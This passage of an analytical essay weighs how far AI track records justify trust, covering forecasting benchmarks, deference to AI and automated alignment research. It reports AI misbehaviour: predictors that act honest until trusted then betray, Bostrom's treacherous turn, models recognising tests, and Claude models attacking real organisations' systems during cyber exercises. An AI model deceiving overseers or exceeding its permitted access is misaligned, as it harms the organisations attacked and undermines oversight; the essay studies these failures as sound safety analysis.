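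Arora and colleagues argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. It compares the agency's loss with what would have happened if events had reacted to its actual choices while it secretly made a different one. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agency's loss with what it would have lost by making the same choice from the beginning, with events reacting to that choice. Let xₜ be the agency's choice in round t, and let ℓₜ be the loss in that round, which may depend on every choice so far:

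ordinary regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y)

If the agency chooses at random, the first sum becomes its expected loss, and ordinary regret also compares expected losses. The two kinds of regret are equal when nothing reacts to the agency's choices. In the example, ordinary regret is 0, while policy regret is 100, or 0.1 a week. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret by learning "how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret when an opponent adapts to the learner.

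No rule can guarantee that average policy regret will shrink to zero. Arora and colleagues prove this with a trap like the two roads. The agency must pick one of two forecasters in the first week, and any rule picks one of them with a probability of at least ½. Suppose picking this forecaster leads to a loss of 1 in every later week, whatever the agency does then, and picking the other leads to no loss. The expected policy regret is then at least 0.5 for every week after the first. The ordinary regret is zero, because both forecasters have the same loss in each later week.

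A guarantee is possible if events react only to the agency's last few choices. The agency keeps the same forecaster for a block of weeks, then updates its weights using the average loss over the block. That average mostly measures how well the agency does when it relies on that forecaster consistently.

The agency learns much more slowly this way. Because it sees only what happens under the forecaster it chose, the limit on average regret for two methods and 1,000 rounds is 0.053 even without blocks. If each choice affects events for one further week, blocks of ten weeks give a limit of 0.27 on average policy regret. If the effect lasts four weeks, blocks of 25 weeks raise the limit to 0.42. Blocks don't help with permanent effects, such as the human's lost skill.

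### Predictors that behave well until it matters

A predictor might also deliberately react to being trusted. In the basic game, averaging copes with deceivers because each deception causes only a small loss and reduces the deceiver's weight. Herrmann argues similarly that experts can't often manipulate a policy maker, because they first have to earn influence with good forecasts and they lose it when they give bad ones.

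Herrmann also describes work by Truong and colleagues on how a malicious expert could do the most damage. When loss was the distance between forecast and outcome, the expert's best strategy in a restricted setting was to forecast honestly until it had enough weight, then lie. This expert had to know the outcomes in advance, as well as everyone else's forecasts. Herrmann expects real manipulators, who lack this knowledge, to be less effective.

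This is much less reassuring if a single betrayal can cause a loss of 1,000. Suppose the AI forecasts well for 99 weeks and then misleads the agency in week 100, when the human would have caused no loss. The AI would lose influence afterwards, but it may no longer need any. If the agency divides its supplies using weights suited to losses of at most 1, it trusts the AI with 99% of them in week 100 and loses about 990. With weights suited to losses of up to 1,000, it loses about 500. An agency that had relied entirely on the AI would need 5,000 weeks of the AI's usual advantage of 0.2 to make up for the betrayal.

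The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goals conflict with its developers' would have reason to behave well while they can still shut it down or retrain it. It would act on its real goals once it was too powerful for them to stop. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". Unlike the deceivers in the prediction game, this AI doesn't have to reveal itself before the decisive moment, so its earlier record can be perfect.

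By Bayes' rule, such a record may prove little. Suppose the developers think there is a 1% chance that their model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If such a model would recognise every test, it would pass them all, just as a trustworthy model would, so after 10,000 passes the chance is still 1%. But if it would mistake 1 test in 100 for real use and misbehave, 300 passes reduce the chance to about 0.05%.

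Bostrom's argument shows that the value of passing tests depends on whether the model can recognise them. It doesn't show that any particular model has hidden goals, and it applies only to models that can plan ahead and control their behaviour well enough never to reveal such goals.

### Whether current models recognise tests

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it and said it would prefer them to be honest about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a technical report on the company's new models, listed more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as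 intended. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that safety is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

That inference seems right about how much the scores prove, though a model that recognises a test might still act the same without one. The honesty experiment with OpenAI's o3 is more direct evidence, because what the model had learned about its grader strongly affected whether it kept its promise.

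OpenAI explains that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it, it will behave well in real use only where it still believes this. It might, for example, conclude that nobody keeps logs when it handles sensitive data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### When models treat real systems as part of a test

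A model can also make the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models were doing exercises to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

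Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also assumed the outside systems it attacked were part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they were reckless about possible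 harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, so these were not cases of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The four cases do show that a model can have serious problems despite a good record. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found no other cases as serious as these four. But in simulations that recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

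These percentages are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, whenever one of these models took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described something about the situation as fake. Still, the contrast shows that an overall failure rate can be tiny simply because the dangerous conditions are rare.

The incidents also show why the rule of three needs independent trials. Opus 4.7 ran the same exercise four times and mistook the same real company for its target every time. Similarly, a thousand passes on nearly identical tests may provide little more evidence than one pass.

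A single good result can mislead too. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but when researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

### Reducing the dependence on past behaviour

An agency can reduce the stakes instead of waiting for a longer record. If it always keeps nine tenths of its supplies on high ground, its largest loss falls from 1,000 to 100, and the limit on its average regret reaches 1 after 3,466 weeks instead of about 347,000. Similarly, Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

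But the people running those exercises thought they *were* cut off. A limit on losses is only as reliable as the safeguard that enforces it, and the rule of three applies to safeguards as well. The agency should therefore check that its store on high ground would stay dry, without relying on the AI's flood forecasts.

Testers can also vary the conditions, and Anthropic has added exercises like the ones that went wrong. But each condition needs its own trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 clean trials, so ten conditions need about 3,000. The tests also have to be realistic enough that the model can't distinguish them from real use. Anthropic finds this difficult, partly because its simulations include messages that sound as if a language model wrote them.

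Evidence about *why* a model behaves as it does can help with conditions that nobody has tested. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack with different clues and recorded how often the model continued to access the real company's systems:

| Added clue | Continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
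| An instruction to the model forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. From this, one can predict that clear limits on an exercise's scope would help, which the original record alone could not have shown. But the notice only reduced access to the company's systems and did not eliminate it, and the finding may not apply to other models. Mythos 5, for example, continued despite stronger signs that its actions could do real harm.

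Evidence about how a model was trained can help too. In a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's released models did. This gives developers a reason to remove such settings from training before any failure appears in a model's record.

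Looking inside a model could in principle reveal a plan that its behaviour hides, but the evidence from these methods is still weak. Anthropic's analysis of the models' internal activity only weakly suggested that some of their statements didn't match their internal state. The company also didn't find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Developers can combine this evidence with a track record, but it isn't yet strong enough to replace limits on the harm a failure can cause.

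## What the records of AI and human predictors support

The agency's two forecasters are invented, but researchers have compared real human predictors with formulas and computers for more than seventy years. How strongly these comparisons support trusting one method over another depends on the same conditions as for the agency's record: a shared pool, relevant past cases, trustworthy scoring and limited losses.

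### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making predictions about a person. A clinician makes a judgement after studying the person's file and often interviewing them, while a statistical method puts facts from the file into a fixed formula or table. Meehl collected about twenty studies comparing the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would violate parole or a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

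In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 136 such studies. On average, the statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviews, even though these gave them more information. The statistical methods probably did better partly because, unlike people, they always give the same answer to the same facts.

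These records meet some of the conditions well. The two methods usually predicted the same outcomes for similar people, so a different mix of easy and hard cases is unlikely to explain the result. Anyone can also check, without relying on either method, whether a prisoner violated parole. The reference class is a bigger problem, because an average over 136 studies doesn't show that a formula built with one hospital's patients will work at another. Some predictions also change the outcome. A clinician who expects a patient to attempt suicide will try to prevent it, and if the clinician succeeds, the prediction counts as wrong. Overall, the records give a hospital reason to put more weight on the formula at first, but it should also score both methods on its own patients.

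The evidence for modern medical AI is weaker than its reputation suggests. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians, only a tiny fraction of which had a design that could support the claim. Researchers typically trained a model on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, sometimes giving clinicians the same limited information as the model. That measures how well each can use those data, but not how well a doctor does in a clinic, where they can also examine the patient.

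### The broken-leg case

Meehl also described a situation in which people should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic field. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate, because the formula's record, however good, comes from evenings when the professor could walk.

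A broken leg is easy to recognise, and its effect on cinema visits is obvious. But people risk treating too many cases as similar exceptions. A clinician can find something unusual about almost any patient, and most of it won't affect the outcome.

Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, because each right override corrects an error and each wrong one replaces a correct prediction. Suppose a formula is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician overrides it in 50 cases. If 30 of the overrides are right, the number of correct predictions rises to 900 + 30 − 20, or 910. If only 20 are right, it falls to 890. The clinician's accuracy on all patients doesn't show whether most of her overrides are right.

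Hospitals can test whether a clinician's overrides improve on a formula by recording the formula's prediction before each override. The formula combined with that clinician's overrides then becomes another method in the pool, with its own track record, and exponential weighting can compare it with the formula alone.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has a much larger and more recent record. Every six hours, it forecasts each storm's path and wind strength up to five days ahead. Its specialists start from the output of many computer models. Some solve the equations of atmospheric physics, while others rely on statistics from past storms. In 2025 the center also began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind.

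Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compared all of these for the 2025 season. The table gives some average track errors in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres). The two "consensus" columns show combinations of other models. One is a simple average, and the other, HCCA, weights its models by past performance.

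| Ocean and days ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | Weighted consensus | Simple consensus | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 135 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 116 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 87 |
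| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's average error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 18% lower than the official forecast's. Its average error five days ahead was slightly higher than the official forecast's in the Atlantic but 22% lower in the eastern Pacific.

DeepMind did even better in 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), its track errors up to September 6 were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October.

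In several ways, this is close to an ideal prediction game. All the methods in the table forecast the same storms at the same times, and the storms don't react to the forecasts. The center that issues the official forecast also decides afterwards where each storm was, which takes some judgement. But this judgement typically changes a storm's recorded position by only five or ten miles, and any bias would probably favour the official forecast, which DeepMind still beat.

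The record provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The 103 three-day forecasts for the Atlantic covered only about eleven storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share mistakes. Only one of the ten named storms in the 2026 Atlantic season became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Still, DeepMind's lead is unlikely to be luck, because it has held in two oceans and two seasons.

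### What the hurricane record compares

The specialists who issue the official forecast can see DeepMind's forecast first, so the comparison is between one model and people who use many models, including that one. In the terms of the prediction game, the official forecast's regret relative to DeepMind's model was about 15 nautical miles for three-day forecasts in the Atlantic.

Some of this regret was unavoidable in 2025, because the model was new and had no record. By 2026 the specialists had a season's results to learn from, but they also want forecasts to be steady, which average track error doesn't measure. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use for deciding on an evacuation, so the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's average error was substantially lower than the official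 forecast's, but its predicted track jumped about while the official one moved gradually east. Local 10 quotes James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, who thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. If the score also penalised sudden changes, the official forecast would do better and might beat DeepMind's.

The AI's advantage also doesn't extend to storm intensity. In 2025, DeepMind's average error for wind speed three days ahead was the same as the official forecast's in the Atlantic and 23% higher in the eastern Pacific. In early September 2026, the two were about equally accurate on intensity, and the weighted consensus was more accurate than both.

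Other AI models have different records. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than those of a simple method based on past storms. Its developers have since introduced a correction that reduced these errors by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 season. They already knew that season's outcomes, so the next season will be a better test. The record therefore supports trusting DeepMind's model about tracks, but it is much weaker evidence about AI forecasts in general.

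Human forecasters may also be most useful when the stakes are highest. When a storm strengthens very suddenly, people on the coast may have little time to leave. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models in the comparison. DeepMind's model was available for only part of that period, so the result doesn't show that people are better at this than the newest AI. They might be, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), in which Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, says that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. Such data could reveal a "broken leg", an unusual fact that the algorithm doesn't take into account.

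### Weighting hurricane models by their records

The center's weighted consensus is a working example of meta-induction, although it doesn't use exponential weighting. Simon, Penny and colleagues (2018), in *A description of the real-time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach*, explain that it weights each model based on a set of earlier forecasts and corrects for the models' known biases. For example, if a model has usually placed storms too far west, the consensus shifts that model's track east.

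In 2025 the weighted consensus had lower track errors in the Atlantic than any of its component models that the center scored alongside it. At three days, its average error was 87.4 nautical miles, compared with 100.4 for the best of those models. This is a better result than the regret guarantee ensures, and it happened because the models made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

But DeepMind's model had an error of only 66.5, and it wasn't in the pool. The National Hurricane Center added it to some of its consensus methods in 2026. The center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists it as an ingredient of the simple track consensus but not of the weighted one.

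Weighting by past performance isn't always better than a simple average. The weighted consensus beat the simple one at every lead time in the Atlantic in 2025, but over the three years from 2023 to 2025 the simple average was slightly better at long range. Weights based on a few seasons partly reflect luck, and if the models are about equally good, ignoring small differences between their records can be safer.

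### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of subjects than hurricanes, including elections, wars and company results. The most demanding human benchmark is *superforecasters*, people selected for outstanding records in earlier tournaments. ForecastBench compares AI systems with them on a continually updated set of questions about future events, so the answers cannot have been in the systems' training data.

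In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Parity is therefore plausible, though the result is also compatible with a small lead for either side.

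The comparison has a serious weakness, because the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and the newest systems didn't answer the same questions. The difference in the mix of questions can distort the comparison. A statistical adjustment has to allow for differences in difficulty, and the institute warns that it becomes less reliable over time.

How AI systems compare with human forecasters also depends on the kind of question. Some ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and suit systems that can process many numbers quickly. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often need judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted that in April the superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts,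 so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it took its figures from the public leaderboard. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions as well.

Entrants also receive the current market price for these questions, which is already a forecast by a crowd of people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Copying the price is sensible in meta-induction, but a system's score on these questions doesn't show that it could replace the crowd. If everyone stopped trading and followed the AI, it would lose the market price, one of its best sources.

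### AI bots against professional forecasters

In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 questions. This avoids the problem of comparing records on different questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the tournament's other questions, so luck on these 99 didn't affect the selection.

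The score compares the two teams directly, and zero means they did equally well. In 2026 the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were still slightly ahead, but 99 questions are too few to show which team is better. If the true gap is 1.25, it would take about 840 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors.

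The result also depends on whether one counts wins or averages scores. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were almost equal. Someone who wants to be closer to the truth as often as possible therefore has a reason to follow the professionals, while someone who cares about the average score has little reason to prefer either team.

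Combining the bots' forecasts improved their scores when the teams were small. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse, because a team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts, so weak bots counted as much as strong ones. Exponential weighting would gradually have reduced the weak bots' influence.

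These records meet the conditions for meta-induction better than most, since the outcomes are public and every question counts about equally. The same features limit what they support. They provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade, because all the tournament's questions had answers by the end of May 2026, or about forecasts where one mistake could be disastrous, because no question carried that risk. The bots have probably improved since then. The best of Metaculus's own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

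### The argument for replacing one's own judgement

If a record does show that an AI is better than you at some kind of prediction, you could treat its forecast as one piece of evidence among others. You could instead practise *preemption*, which means replacing your own reasons with an authority's verdict.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) traces the main argument for preemption to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you, you will do best by adopting its view outright, because any compromise moves you away from the more reliable source and makes you less accurate on average.

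The argument works well for yes-or-no questions, where exactly one of two predictors is right whenever they disagree. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a human 80%. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap of 10 percentage points, so the gap equals the share of questions only the AI gets right minus the share only the human gets right. The AI must therefore be right in most of their disagreements. If the two shares are 15% and 5%, for example, it is right in three out of four. Someone who can't tell which disagreements are more likely to favor the human should follow the AI in all of them.

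But the argument still allows the human to contribute in two ways. People may be able to recognise a small group of disagreements in which they are usually right, as in the broken-leg case. And if the forecasts are numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, the two errors may partly cancel.

### What a less accurate forecaster can add

Suppose the AI and the human both forecast the height of the river in metres. Neither is biased, so each one's errors average about zero. Their typical errors, measured as standard deviations, are a = 0.10 for the AI and h = 0.15 for the human. The correlation r between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion.

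If the AI gets a share w of the weight and the human gets the rest, the combined forecast has this squared error on average:

w²·a² + (1 − w)²·h² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·a·h

The last term is the cost of sharing mistakes. The total is smallest when:

w = (h² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

With a correlation of 0.5, w is 0.015/0.0175, or 86%. If the AI forecasts 3.0 metres and the human 3.4, the best combination is about 3.06. Its typical error is 0.098, slightly less than the AI's 0.10. Other correlations give different results:

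| Correlation | Best weight for the AI | Typical error with the best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 0.098 | 0.119 |

The human forecast adds nothing when the correlation reaches a/h, here 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. Above that, its weight becomes negative. A human forecast above the AI's is then a sign that the AI's is too high, so the best combination is lower than the AI's forecast. Few people should use a negative weight, because it depends on knowing the correlation very precisely.

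The track-record argument for preemption is therefore wrong as a general claim about numerical forecasts. If the errors are unrelated, combining the forecasts reduces the typical error by 17%, even though the human is much less accurate. The argument relies only on each forecaster's accuracy, but whether to combine their forecasts also depends on how their errors are related.

In practice, though, preemption can be close to the best policy. With a correlation of 0.5, ignoring the human's prediction reduces accuracy by only 2%, while weighting the two equally makes the error 9% larger than the AI's. The combination is more accurate than the AI alone only if the human gets less than about 29% of the weight. A person who gives her own opinion "a fair hearing" could easily give it more weight than that.

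The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much official hurricane forecasts could add to DeepMind's. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 82% of the official one. If we can use average distances as the error sizes in the formula, the official forecast adds nothing once the correlation between the two forecasts' errors reaches 0.82. A correlation that high is quite possible, since the specialists look at DeepMind's forecast and the other models before making their own.

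Combining two forecasters helps more when they are equally good. If both have a typical error of 0.10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an equally weighted average of their forecasts has a typical error of 0.087. So if AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters, that is a reason to use both rather than replace the people, unless the people cost more than the extra accuracy is worth.

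Exponential weighting doesn't find these mixtures by itself, because it is designed to match the best *single* method. The agency can solve this by adding fixed mixtures to its pool, such as 86% AI and 14% human, and treating each as another forecaster. It then doesn't have to estimate the correlation.

### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange rejects preemption for AI mainly because the AI may have missed something. An authority lacks some of the information its users have, and an AI's impressive record can lead people to assume that its verdict already takes their reasons into account. Its mistakes may also be hard to notice, because its answers lack the hesitation or self-doubt a human expert might show. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who adopts the verdict gives up her own understanding of the case without gaining another.

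For some systems, the objection about hesitation is weaker than it was. DeepMind's hurricane model can generate 1,000 scenarios for a storm, and if these spread widely, forecasters can see that the track is uncertain. The objection about missing information is more serious, and the formula supports it because someone with different information is likely to make different mistakes, which lowers the correlation.

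Lange proposes treating an AI's output as a *contributory* reason, to be weighed with one's own. On this "total evidence" view, people should defer to an AI with an established advantage unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
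- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The first two conditions fit well with meta-induction because they concern whether the record applies to the case and whether it is accurate. The disagreement condition also makes sense, though averaging the two authorities' forecasts would usually be better than declining to defer to one of them when the forecasts are numerical.

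The last condition covers broken-leg cases, but it is far too easy to meet. A flood forecaster who has just walked along the river will nearly always have noticed something the AI didn't consider, and Lange doesn't say how important the new information has to be. A stricter version would allow people to override the AI only for kinds of reasons that have a good track record, such as a landslide or a broken gauge, and would require them to write the reason down before the outcome is known.

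Lange's rule is also closer to preemption than his description suggests. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers to the AI. In the opening example, an agency with no special information would adopt the AI's 20% and ignore the human's 70%, as a supporter of preemption would. A rule that really treated the AI's output as one reason among others would give the human's forecast some weight every week, as the combination formula does.

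Lange also offers an argument that doesn't depend on current accuracy. People who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice when the AI has gone wrong, much like the human forecaster in the earlier example who stops visiting the river once the agency relies on the AI. His view keeps people involved. If deferring does erode these skills, it could be reasonable to accept a small loss of accuracy now to keep a second forecaster who can still do the job. How large a loss is worth accepting depends on how quickly people lose the skills and how often the AI fails, and Lange's argument doesn't settle either.

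### How well people combine their judgement with an AI's

The formula shows how well the best combination could do, but people don't usually calculate weights. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

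Combining people with an AI tended to improve on the people alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

The formula predicts this pattern if people give themselves too much weight. In the river example, an equal average has an error of 0.109, which is lower than the human's 0.15 but higher than the AI's. The experiments don't establish that overweighting is the cause, because people may also have trouble recognising which of the AI's answers are wrong. The studies appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. As AI improves, human involvement will tend to reduce accuracy on more tasks, unless people get better at knowing when to intervene.

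The experiments also don't show that people have nothing to contribute, since a team can perform badly even when each member has useful information. The agency can measure the value of the human's information separately from the team's performance by asking for the human's forecast *before* showing them the AI's, then combining the two by a rule. This prevents the human from drifting towards the AI's answer, which would raise the correlation between their errors, and lets the agency measure how much the human would add. After 100 weeks, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.075, which is just precise enough to distinguish it from the 0.67 at which the human's forecast stops being useful.

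## Whether a track record can justify handing alignment research to AI

AI developers face a choice like the agency's when they decide who should do *alignment research*, meaning research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People have led this work so far, but AI models can now propose methods and test them without help, and some of these methods have scored better than people's. The argument for handing over more of the work runs like this:

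1. On past alignment tasks, AI researchers have done as well as human ones or better.
2. The next tasks are similar to the past ones in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore, AI researchers will probably do at least as well as human ones on the next tasks.
4. Therefore, developers should rely on AI researchers for those tasks.

The last step also assumes that mistakes on the next tasks won't be much more harmful or much harder to notice than mistakes on past tasks.

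### Research with a score to raise

The best evidence that AI can outperform human alignment researchers comes from two studies at Anthropic. In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

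PGR = (accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI team reached 0.97 in five days, with about 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

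The AI's methods didn't always work elsewhere. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The researchers tried only one of the AI's ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected their simple implementation was at fault. Anthropic also acknowledges that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it has a single objective score.

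In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test covering ten ways in which models misbehave. For each one, the process was:

1. Four AI agents survey earlier research.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results.
3. Another copy reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers.
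4. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks.
5. The five copies see each other's scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes, combined across benchmarks as a geometric mean. A method that closes 40%, 60% and 90% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 60%, but one that makes no progress on any one of them scores zero. Chen and colleagues give these results for the best methods:

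| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how people measure the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
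| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the AI had never seen. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although even these had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a separate week-long run, the AI reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

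However, the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten of the best methods, and with five of them it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their tests could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

### How fair the comparison with people was

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The AI's best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human result closed 20% of the gap.

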